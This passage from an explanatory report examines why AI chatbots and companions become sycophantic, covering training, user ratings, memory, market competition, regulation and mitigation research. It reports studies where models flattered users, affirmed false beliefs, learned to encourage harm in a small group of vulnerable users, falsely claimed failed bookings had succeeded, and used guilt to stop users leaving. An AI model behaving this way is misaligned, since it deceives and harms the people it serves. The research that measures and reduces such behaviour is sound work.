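The effects of the raters' lean and a weak penalty multiply, so it makes little sense to ask which contributes more. In the worked example, if raters had no lean, the model would agree half the time even with the weakest penalty. With a lean of five points, it agrees between 55% and 88% of the time, depending on the penalty strengths in the table.

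Training on preferences isn't the only source of sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, before the reinforcement learning stage. Some kinds increased during that stage. Yet when the researchers used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from a related model, two kinds of sycophancy decreased. One of them, repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, had increased during reinforcement learning. The same reward model can evidently have different effects depending on which replies it scores and how the developer uses it.

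The judge may also be another AI model working from written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether criteria for admirable qualities could reward agreement by accident. They asked Claude Opus to write criteria for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position".

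The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with criteria that either promoted or discouraged each of 20 qualities. After ten training steps, the two groups' average rates of inappropriate agreement differed by only 0.3 percentage points. After 1,000 steps, the rate was 39.9% for the copies trained with the promoting criteria and 36.9% for the copies trained with the discouraging criteria. The difference is modest, and the researchers had looked for qualities likely to produce one. Randomly chosen qualities had effects in both directions. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can train a model to be more sycophantic even if no rater preferred agreement.

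### When users supply the ratings

Paid judgements are expensive, but users press the thumbs-up button for free. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined what users reward in practice. They looked for conversations in which Claude might distort someone's beliefs, make their moral judgements for them or take over decisions that depended on their values. Examples included Claude calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and writing whole messages for users to send to people they were dating.

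Anthropic reported that severe cases were rare, occurring in one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject. But among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This held for all three kinds of harm.

When there were signs that users had sent a message Claude drafted, or done something else that seemed contrary to their values, the share of positive ratings fell well below average. Some wrote that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. But ratings stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Someone who regrets a message to a former partner knows that something went wrong, but someone who still believes in a conspiracy doesn't. Asking for ratings later would therefore catch some mistakes and miss others.

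This is the most direct evidence that immediate approval and later judgement can differ, but it has weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues treated expressions of regret as one sign that harm had occurred, so the low ratings in those cases partly reflect how the cases were identified. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply.

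Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over someone's judgement, generated 32 replies to each and picked the ones the reward model scored highest. Selecting replies this way didn't change how often Claude took over the person's judgement. A carefully trained reward model may therefore be less biased than raw thumbs-up ratings, though this one didn't solve the problem.

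In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a model might learn from users' ratings alone. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users told a chatbot acting as a therapist about a temptation such as drug use. Most rewarded sound advice, but a few rewarded encouragement to give in.

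Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from details about their character and encouraged them, while advising everyone else properly. This was dangerous for users with those traits, but a developer checking average behaviour would have barely noticed it, and the model scored no worse on standard sycophancy tests than it had before training.

The model's behavior depends on whether it can tell users apart. If it can't, it gives everyone what the majority prefers, which is why averaging erased the minority's preferences in the earlier example. If it can, it learns to give each group what that group rewards. That would help people who want to be challenged but endanger people who reward encouragement to harm themselves.

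Another experiment shows what can happen when users rate a chatbot before they can check what it told them. Simulated users asked the chatbot to book travel, but its booking tool failed. They couldn't see the failure and tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted it. After training, the chatbot often told them that the booking had succeeded, and a real traveller would not find out otherwise until the airport, long after giving the rating.

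Williams and colleagues used language models to simulate users and designed some of them to rate bad advice highly. The experiments show that a model can learn to exploit such users even if they are a very small group. Because the users were simulated, the experiments can't show how many real people give such ratings or how quickly a commercial model would learn from them.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

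On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o much more flattering, and began withdrawing it three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It also acknowledged that no single default personality could suit 500 million weekly users.

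The second explanation, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more specific. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose the main reward scores agreeing replies 0.10 lower than challenging ones, while users' ratings score them 0.40 higher. If the developer gives the ratings 10% of the total weight, agreeing replies score 0.05 lower overall. At a penalty strength of 0.1, a model that initially agreed 50% of the time would then agree 38% of the time. If the developer raises the weight to 30% without changing either reward, agreeing replies score 0.05 higher overall, and the model agrees 62% of the time. OpenAI hasn't given the real weights in either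 account.

Before a release, OpenAI gives a small group of users the new version and compares their responses with those of people using the old one. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), cites four OpenAI employees who said that users preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the version was too eager to validate people and to keep conversations going. OpenAI released it anyway, and later wrote that it had relied on the positive signals from users.

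The public response was harsher. When one user mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the complaints as coming from OpenAI's most vocal users, so the complaints aren't evidence that the average user disliked the update. People may also have enjoyed individual replies in the test but objected once they noticed the pattern or saw other people's examples.

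The episode is good evidence that a company can select a sycophantic model by following users' approval, because OpenAI relied on that approval both in training and in deciding to release the update. It is weaker evidence about how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, and called its diagnosis an early assessment. Withdrawing the update didn't completely remove the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic.

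### Training for warmth

Training a model to sound kind can make it agreeable even if the developer ignores ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their content. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies through supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward.

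The warm models made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, medicine and conspiracy theories.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 percentage points |
| A mistaken belief about the answer | 11.0 points |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 points |

Sad users were therefore more likely than others to suffer from the change. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathizes and agrees.

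To check whether training itself caused the errors, the researchers trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than before to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as the originals on most standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem.

But the experiment doesn't show that a friendly tone alone causes sycophancy. The warm style included validating language as well as sympathy and informality, so the models may have learned to agree partly because their training examples contained more phrases of agreement. The experiment also used questions with definite answers, mostly on subjects that people don't discuss with companions. In a smaller test on personal advice, the researchers found early signs that warm models also affirmed users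 when they shouldn't have.

These results make it harder to separate people's preference for warmth from a preference for agreement. If a company trains a model to be warm to suit the adolescents who preferred a friend-like chatbot, it may also make the model more likely to agree with them, even if they didn't want agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that this may happen partly because people often soften the truth to be kind, and a model trained on their writing can pick up the habit.

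### Memory and user profiles

Training sets a model's general tendency to agree, but what a companion remembers about a user can make it more agreeable in a particular conversation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with 3,298 messages from invented users. Each message contained a claim that might deserve correction. They sometimes placed a paragraph about the user before the message, much as a companion with a memory might.

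When the profile matched the user, the models agreed inappropriately about 7 percentage points more often. All 14 models became more sycophantic, by anywhere from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the person and the claim.

Long conversations had smaller effects than the profile did. When the researchers used a long personal conversation instead of the profile, inappropriate agreement rose by about 2 points, even if the conversation had been with a different invented user. A long exchange about science and mathematics slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. Placing either kind of conversation between the profile and the message weakened the profile's effect, perhaps because the model gave less weight to earlier text.

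The study used artificial users and fixed conversations, so it can't show how often memory causes sycophancy in a real companion. OpenAI wrote in its second account that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but said it had no evidence of a general increase. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Jain and colleagues, which found that both past conversations and stored profiles made models agree more.

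The model's memory of the woman might include a note that she thinks people get tired of her. The model could use the note to infer that one cancelled dinner has revived an old fear, or it could treat the note as fact and agree that people do tire of her. If she rates the agreeing reply highly because it seems to know her, and the developer trains on such ratings, later models will be more likely to use stored memories about users in the same way.

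## Whether competition rewards the most validating model

A company decides how far training pushes its model towards agreement, and it can reverse course, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. But if customers choose the models that agree with them, a company that makes its model franker will lose customers to a rival. On the most pessimistic view, each company then makes its model a little more validating than its rivals' until all the models flatter their users.

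Competition pushes companies to make their models more validating only if four things are true. Users must respond to the difference between a more and a less validating model. They must want more agreement than they get now. They must act on that wish by switching, paying or coming back more often. And companies must earn more from the extra agreement than it costs them in lost trust and legal liability. If any of these is false, competition gives companies no reason to increase agreement, though it may still keep agreement at its current level.

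### Thirty economic decisions

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether users want more agreement. In the study, 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, mostly for small amounts of real money. The decisions included dividing $3 with a stranger, investing in a fund and estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking for up to four minutes with one of two chatbots. One behaved like an ordinary commercial assistant, and the other had extra instructions to help people feel confident in their leaning.

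Even the default chatbot was sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62% supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. Users therefore heard mostly reasons to do what they were already inclined to do, whether that was sharing the $3 or keeping it. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that people with opposite leanings would end up further apart.

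Among people who decided alone, those leaning in opposite directions made choices about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The default chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth, while the more sycophantic version left it about the same.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the default chatbot brought people's views closer together because even its slanted advice contained useful information. More than a third of the considerations it raised went against the user's leaning, and people who talked to it made smaller errors on questions with a correct answer. They also suggest that experienced users expect some flattery and discount it. The views of people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those of other people, but these users may differ from occasional users in many other ways.

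After each conversation, people rated the chatbot and said whether they would like the same one for a later conversation, without knowing which version they had used. These answers are the results that matter most for competition. The researchers acted on the choices of a random 1% of participants, so people had a small reason to answer honestly. They also varied the underlying model, which gives a useful comparison.

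| What people reported | More sycophantic version compared with default | GPT-5.2 compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, out of 5 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment, out of 5 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanting the same chatbot again | −1.5 percentage points | +5.3 points |

Extra sycophancy made the chatbot slightly less popular. The differences are tiny, and the one for wanting the same chatbot again isn't statistically significant by the usual standard. But the margin of error for that difference extends to a loss of about three points and includes almost no gain. On decisions like these, a company would attract more users by improving its model than by making it more flattering.

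To see what companies supply, Conlon and Schwardmann also sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and scored the first replies. Every model raised more supporting than opposing considerations overall, but none was as sycophantic as the experiment's more sycophantic version. The average score has shown no detectable trend since 2024. They conclude that companies may already provide about as much validation as users want, a level they call users' "bliss point".

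This reading fits the data, but the experiment can't show where that point is. It compared the default only with a more sycophantic version, so people might have liked a franker one even more. Naveed and Fain's experiment partly addresses this, since its participants preferred the default to a version that was franker, though possibly also curter. If both results apply to the same users, the default is near the level of agreement they like most.

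The lack of a trend is also less reassuring for companions than for financial advice. A first reply can't show whether a model gives way when a user objects, and the opening messages were all about the 30 economic decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann gave nearly all the models their own instructions, whereas a companion app adds a character, a memory and its own instructions. A companion company could have made its product far more agreeable since 2024 without affecting these scores.

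### Decisions about other people

Someone estimating a tax bill mainly wants the right answer, but the woman whose friend Maya keeps cancelling also wants to hear that she has behaved well. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's identities are involved. Their participants were keener to consult AI about problems with a correct answer than about moral ones, so the study mostly shows what people want from an adviser rather than from a companion.

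Two experiments on personal problems, one by Ibrahim and colleagues and one by Cheng and colleagues, did not let people compare an agreeing chatbot with an ordinary default model. They seem at first to show a much stronger preference for agreement, but a company deciding whether to make its product more validating needs to know whether customers would prefer the new version to the one they already have.

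Hall and Hart compared a default model with a more validating one on relationship problems, and people liked the two about equally. Without figures, we can't rule out a modest preference for extra validation. Still, people in three experiments on three kinds of topic showed no clear preference for more agreement than default models already give.

In two of those three, people also liked a franker version less than the default. Competition may therefore mostly deter companies from making their models much franker, which would risk losing users, while giving them little reason to make the models more flattering, which would gain few. That is better than a race towards total flattery, but a company acting alone may still find it hard to reduce the agreement its users are used to.

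If most users neither favor nor avoid a model that agrees with them slightly more, their preferences also won't stop a company from adding agreement for some other reason, such as pleasing the few users who want much more of it.

### Noticing the difference and acting on it

People can tell agreeable chatbots from challenging ones when the difference is large. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, participants' perceptions of the three chatbots matched the instructions each had been given. But users can reward agreement without recognising it. A returning user earns the company just as much whether they enjoy being flattered or mistake agreement for fairness, as many of Cheng and colleagues' participants did.

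A company can lose business when users recognise the flattery. Some of the ChatGPT users studied by Noshin and colleagues used it only for practical tasks once they felt manipulated. Many believed that OpenAI had made it agreeable to keep people using it. Others carried on, and one warned that lonely people begin to accept the flattery even though it does them no good. The users most likely to leave may therefore be those with other people to talk to, and the customers who remain would object less.

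Conlon and Schwardmann's participants lost nothing by changing chatbots. The woman would lose more, because her companion has a year of stored conversations and a new one would have no information about Maya. Rainie and Husser found that about half of companion users regularly used only one chatbot or personality. This protects a companion from rivals whether it is validating or frank. Competition should be strongest for new users, who judge on first impressions, and Kirk and colleagues found that friendlier chatbots had their largest advantage in the first session.

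None of these experiments tested whether people would pay more for agreement. Some people campaigned hard to keep GPT-4o, but they had many reasons besides its agreeing with them.

A company can also select for agreement even if no customers switch to or from a rival, by testing versions on its own users and keeping the one that brings more of them back, as OpenAI did with its flattering update. Users in such a test see only one version and may not know there is another. For people who stay with one app, these tests probably shape what they get more than competition between companies does.

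### Why pleasing an audience can pay

Economists studied flattery in offices and newspapers before AI companions became common. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) considered workers whose pay depends on a manager's subjective judgement. A manager who can't measure the work directly compares the worker's report with his own opinion, which gives the worker a reason to find out what the manager thinks and repeat it. Prendergast showed that a firm may do better if it doesn't tie pay to the manager's judgement, because the gain in honesty can outweigh the loss of effort.

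A user who rates advice about her own life is in the manager's position. She can't verify whether "Block her" is good advice, so she compares it with what she already believes. Her ratings can therefore reward agreement even if she doesn't enjoy flattery. Ewerhart and Schmitz replied in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. A thumbs-up button is much cruder than the contracts they had in mind, but their result suggests that the problem lies in how we reward advice and that a better reward could reduce it.

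Agreement can also make a source look more competent. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) showed that even a rational customer who doesn't know how good a source is will trust it more when it reports what she expected. Suppose the woman is 80% sure that Maya is to blame. She thinks a new chatbot is equally likely to be an excellent adviser, which is always right, or a poor one, which is right 60% of the time. She would then expect an excellent adviser to blame Maya with 80% probability and a poor one with 56%, so if the chatbot blames Maya, she has reason to think it is more likely to be excellent.

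If the chatbot blames Maya, the woman should raise her estimate of the chance that it is excellent from 50% to 59%. If it defends Maya, she should lower that estimate to 31%. Her reasoning is sound, but it gives a company that wants her trust a reason to make its chatbot take her side.

Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less of this bias when customers get independent evidence of the truth, and find that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce it. That is encouraging for questions such as tomorrow's weather, where users can soon check the answer. But the woman may never learn who was right about three cancelled dinners, in which case she wouldn't credit a rival for correctly defending Maya.

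Newspapers provide some evidence that customers' taste for agreement can shape a real market. In *What Drives Media Slant* (2006), Gentzkow and Shapiro found that American readers preferred papers that shared their politics. Readers' preferences accounted for about 20% of the variation in papers' slant, and the owner's identity accounted for far less.

*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) describes how sycophancy can arise even if nobody rewards agreement. In its model, a company advertises how good its AI is at one subject, such as mathematics. A user then asks about another subject, where the AI may be weaker, and the company wants it to look as good as advertised. The user judges the AI by its answer and sometimes checks that answer against the truth.

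Cheng and Reshidi describe each AI by its precision, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far it moves from the user's prior belief towards its own evidence. Suppose an AI's advertised precision is 0.8 but its real precision on the user's topic is 0.5. If the evidence points 10 units away from her prior belief, an AI as good as advertised would move 8 units, while this one would move 5 if it didn't exaggerate. Because a larger move is a sign of quality, the weaker AI can look better by exaggerating. Its best answer is 6.3 units from her prior belief if she never checks, and still 5.5 if she checks every answer.

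In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, a report names one of two possibilities, and a better source confirms the more likely one more often. Here, by contrast, the answer is an estimate on a scale, and a better source strays further from what the user expected. The quality of the source therefore can't explain why agreement is rewarded. In Cheng and Reshidi's account, the reason is how people check answers.

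A check hurts the weaker AI because the truth tends to lie further from its answers. Even if it answers honestly, each check reduces the user's confidence by an average of:

cost of a check = ½ × (R − 1 − ln R), where R = (1 − real precision) / (1 − advertised precision)

With precisions of 0.5 and 0.8, R is 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and the loss is ½ × (2.5 − 1 − 0.92), or about 0.29, measured in the logarithm of the odds that the AI is as good as advertised. This cuts those odds by about a quarter, so a user who thought the chance was 50% would typically lower it to 43%. If the company had advertised a precision of 0.95, the loss would be 3.35, and the same user would typically lower it to about 3%.

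Now suppose she checks only the answers that surprise her. The AI can then avoid many checks by moving its answers towards what she already believes. With the same precisions of 0.5 and 0.8, by one of Cheng and Reshidi's conditions, the company's best policy must include some sycophancy if she checks practically every answer that differs from her view and less than about 19% of those that match it.

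The woman can't look up the truth about Maya, but she might call Ruth for a second opinion if the chatbot tells her she is being unfair. If it agrees with her, she may just block Maya's number. The same applies to her view of herself. She believes that people tire of her, so she is least likely to call Ruth if the chatbot confirms it. This kind of sycophancy would be more like mirroring than praise.

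Cheng and Reshidi's work is theoretical and has no data on how often users check answers or what companies intend. It also assumes that the company sets a policy for the topics where its AI is weak and that users know this policy, which is a lot to expect of someone who is upset. But the theory implies that a developer could remove every reward for agreement from training and still have a reason to prefer an agreeable model, as long as users check answers more carefully when they dislike them.

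### What companies earn by keeping people talking

A company that sells advertising earns more the longer people talk. A company that charges a monthly fee earns the same however long a subscriber talks, and pays more to run the model for longer conversations. Subscriptions should therefore weaken the incentive to prolong conversations, but not the incentive to make people attached enough to renew. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) argues that advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases all give companies a reason to keep users engaged.

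One study examined how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user in short conversations with six popular apps, 200 for each, and ended every one with a message such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers counted replies that used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user there. Such replies followed 59% of farewells on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none.

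Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras. This is consistent with revenue driving the tactics, but six apps are too few to test that. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising, but among the five apps other than Flourish, they had the two highest rates and the lowest. The audit also can't show intent. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character may plead because a model trained on a lot of fiction has been asked to play a lover.

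To see whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot sent one of six replies, and people could then leave or keep talking. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read the same manipulative replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app, from 0 to 100.

| Reply to the user's goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to stop using the app |
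|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Complaining that the user is leaving already | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Begging the user not to go | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

The hint kept people longest. Those who read it found it more manipulative than an ordinary goodbye, but they were not detectably more inclined to leave the app. Begging and grabbing kept people for less time and made them much more inclined to leave. Customers' anger can therefore deter a company from using tactics that people resent, but it does little to discourage one they hardly mind.

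The effects were proportionally large but small in absolute terms, at most about 80 extra seconds. Three quarters of those who kept writing after a manipulative reply repeated that they were leaving, and many stayed only to be polite or to complain. Enjoyment didn't explain the extra time. Curiosity partly explained it when the chatbot used the hint, and anger partly explained the extra messages. In a third experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't seem to depend on a close relationship.

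In each of these replies, the chatbot objects when the user says she is leaving, rather than agreeing with her. A company that wants people to chat for longer may therefore find that suspense holds them better than validation does. Companies that earn revenue from engagement benefit from whatever keeps people chatting, and we can't assume that the most agreeable model will do this best.

### Different products for different tastes

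Competition can also lead companies to specialise. Suppose companies could sell only Ibrahim and colleagues' three kinds of chatbot, all at the same price, and everyone chose as the participants did. The sycophantic chatbot got 54.6% of first choices, and the more popular of the other two got 25.0%.

If three companies all sold the sycophantic chatbot, each would have a third of the market. A company that switched to a candid one could count on only 25%, so it would have little reason to switch. But if five companies all sold the sycophantic chatbot, each would have 20%, and the first to switch would gain customers. Even if most people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, there can still be a market for a candid one if enough companies compete and people can tell the products apart before they choose.

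A single company can get much the same result by offering settings, such as ChatGPT's controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Settings help people who want a franker companion and reduce the pressure to find one default that suits everybody, but they also let the people who most want agreement get more of it. Default models could then stay the same on average while a minority of users got far more validation than before, and a survey of default models like Conlon and Schwardmann's wouldn't detect the change.

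### What the law adds to the cost

Several governments have recently made validation, or the tactics that often accompany it, more expensive for companies. New York's law addresses agreement most directly. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) bars companies from giving minors replies that "engage in flattery or sycophancy". It also bans emotional appeals and the use of personal details that a minor shared more than twelve hours earlier. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

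The act covers general assistants as well as dedicated companions, and it protects anyone whose age the company hasn't checked. Courts can impose penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and make companies give up their profits. One maximum penalty equals a year's fees from about 100 subscribers paying $20 a month, so penalties from a few cases could exceed what a company earns by flattering teenagers.

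But the act doesn't define sycophancy, so a company can't be sure whether telling a 15-year-old "Most people would be hurt by that" is legal. A cautious company might remove the sympathy along with the flattery. The restrictions don't apply to adults once a company has verified their age, so the act gives companies a strong reason to separate adults from children but much less reason to change what they sell to adults.

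California has also focused on children. Levy reports that a law signed in September requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. Audits make it harder to hide a harmful design. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the package of laws signed that month also limits chatbot sessions. These limits reduce what a company can gain by prolonging sessions.

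Most other state laws do less to change the incentive to agree. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with companion laws by September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect. The twelve laws commonly require companions to tell users that they are talking to AI, protect minors, respond to crises and not pose as licensed professionals. A companion could meet most of these requirements and still take the user's side in every quarrel.

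China's rules apply to adults. According to Chen's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026), they took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that simulate a human personality in sustained emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists a ban on "excessively catering to users" in the same clause as bans on inducing dependency and damaging real relationships. Providers must also let users leave promptly and may not prolong the conversation to stop them, which seems to rule out the hint that worked so well in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment.

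The fines are at most about $15,000 in serious cases and $30,000 where a violation endangers life or health. A large company could treat them as a minor expense, but it couldn't ignore the authorities' power to suspend new registrations or close the service. The rules exclude work assistants and question-answering services that don't provide sustained emotional interaction, so it is unclear how far they restrain a general assistant that some people use for company.

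Federal pressure in the United States has come more from investigation than from legislation. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from users' engagement. Officials who might later bring a case can use such an order to obtain a company's internal tests, though the order itself carries no fine for flattery. Levy reports that Congress has done little to regulate AI and that states are using their own consumer protection laws instead.

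Eight states sued OpenAI under those laws in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. The allegation about adults could matter most for competition. If the states win on it, a company could become liable for how its chatbot treats adults, whom New York's law leaves largely unprotected.

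## What developers could train on instead, and who should decide

Laws can make flattery expensive for companies, but a company that wants less of it still has to choose what to reward its model for. Data on users' immediate approval is plentiful and cheap to collect, while most substitutes cost more or take longer to gather. Researchers have shown that several alternatives reduce sycophancy, but they have seldom checked what users think of the resulting models.

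### Written principles

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. A developer can give a model such a document, ask it which of two replies follows the document better, and train on those judgments instead of users' ratings. This training doesn't reward a reply merely because the user enjoyed it.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude in a text that, by its own account, "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Anthropic wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest" and not "dishonestly diplomatic", to avoid sycophancy, and not to encourage people to rely on it against their real interests.

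OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that applies directly to companions. OpenAI warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" will fail people where they most need it, but that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" may become paternalistic. OpenAI's example is a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made. By the same reasoning, a chatbot could ask the woman whose friend Maya keeps cancelling whether she will still want to block Maya next week, and accept her choice if she says yes.

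Principles like these leave the hard cases to whichever model applies them. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to handle difficult ones. A model that grades replies may also reward validation without being told to, as Claude Opus's criteria for supportiveness did, and could easily interpret OpenAI's instruction to "act with care" as a call for validation.

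OpenAI's newer models follow its principles more often. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) gave OpenAI's models 596 short prompts and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the replies. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. But the prompts ranged from writing haiku to handling sensitive topics, and Guo and Wolfe give no separate figure for sycophancy. They also used only simple, everyday scenarios, whereas Anthropic found twice as much sycophancy in conversations where users pushed back.

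Anthropic has better evidence on personal advice. *Anthropic Reduces Claude's Flattery in Relationship Advice* (2026) reports that Anthropic halved Claude's sycophancy in relationship guidance with retraining that included evaluations based on the constitution, though the principles may explain only part of the drop.

### Replies that everyone involved could accept

*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that models flatter users partly because they ignore everyone else. Given the woman's message, a model trained with this method would list the people her decision affects, such as Maya and perhaps a mutual friend. It would then write several replies, some from those people's points of view. A frozen copy of the model would play each person, including the woman, and veto any reply that person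 couldn't accept. Training would favour unvetoed replies over vetoed ones.

The researchers trained four small models this way, without any human ratings. The ideal result in every row of the table is zero.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed a user's stated intention to cause harm | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Distance from how often people endorse users who ask for general advice | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |
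| Cleared a Reddit poster whom other readers had blamed | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| Cleared both people when each told their side of a conflict | 62.9% | 26.6% |

The first row counts only replies that took an explicit position. Qwen3-8B, one of the models, took one on 16% of the harmful statements before training and 86% after. Much of the improvement therefore came from getting the model to take a position at all.

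The experiment also shows why training a model to stay neutral doesn't solve the problem. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3-8B to prefer neutral replies, and it took an explicit position on fewer than 1% of the harmful statements. When a user admitted to cheating on a girlfriend, the neutral copy replied that "your feelings are valid" and never mentioned the cheating, while the model trained with vetoes called it "a betrayal of trust". People often read neutral replies as agreement, so the user could reasonably have taken the neutral copy's reply as approval.

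However, the method also made the model more likely to blame posters whom other readers had cleared. The vetoes may contribute, since they give a say to everyone affected, including people who have behaved badly. If Maya had spent two years borrowing money and mocking her friend, a simulated Maya might still veto "Block her." The simulation is also based only on the woman's account, and the researchers acknowledge that it may reproduce stereotypes.

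Some of the trained models began to answer as if they were one of the people in the story, describing their own hurt feelings. An extra round of training fixed this, but it would be an alarming fault in a companion. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't ask any users to rate the new models, so we don't know how much of users' approval a company would lose by adopting the method.

### Scoring tact and judgement separately

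A single rating combines how a reply treats the user with what it concludes. A developer could ask for two scores instead, one for whether the reply shows an understanding of the user's view and one for whether its conclusion is fair. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a reply can do well on one and poorly on the other.

In one study, researchers collected Reddit comments telling people they were in the wrong, and had a model rewrite each comment to acknowledge the person's perspective and emphasise common ground. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases. Yet the rewritten comments scored much higher on common measures of sycophancy, because those measures count validation and a positive tone. A developer who trained a model to lower such scores would penalise tact as well as flattery.

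Isley and colleagues measured favouritism separately by describing each conflict twice, once in the user's own words and once in the third person. A score of 0.5 means that the first-person version received kinder and harsher verdicts than the third-person version equally often, while a score of 0.56 means that kinder verdicts were more common by 12 percentage points.

| Model | No added instruction | Told to be more receptive | Reached a verdict first, then rewrote the reply to be more receptive |
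|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Just asking both models to be more receptive made them favour the user, much as training for warmth did in the experiments by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher. When the models reached a verdict first, their replies became much more receptive but their verdicts hardly changed.

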